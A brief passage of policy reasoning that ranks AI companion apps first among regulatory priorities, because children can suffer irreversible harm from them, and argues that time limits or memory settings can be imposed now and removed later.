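Companion apps move from last place to first because a child can suffer permanent harm without losing any money. Ranking them first assumes that a rare, irreversible harm can outweigh many recoverable losses, and the evidence on how rare that harm is remains poor. Regulators don't have to wait for better evidence, though, because they can easily remove a time limit or memory setting later if it proves unnecessary.
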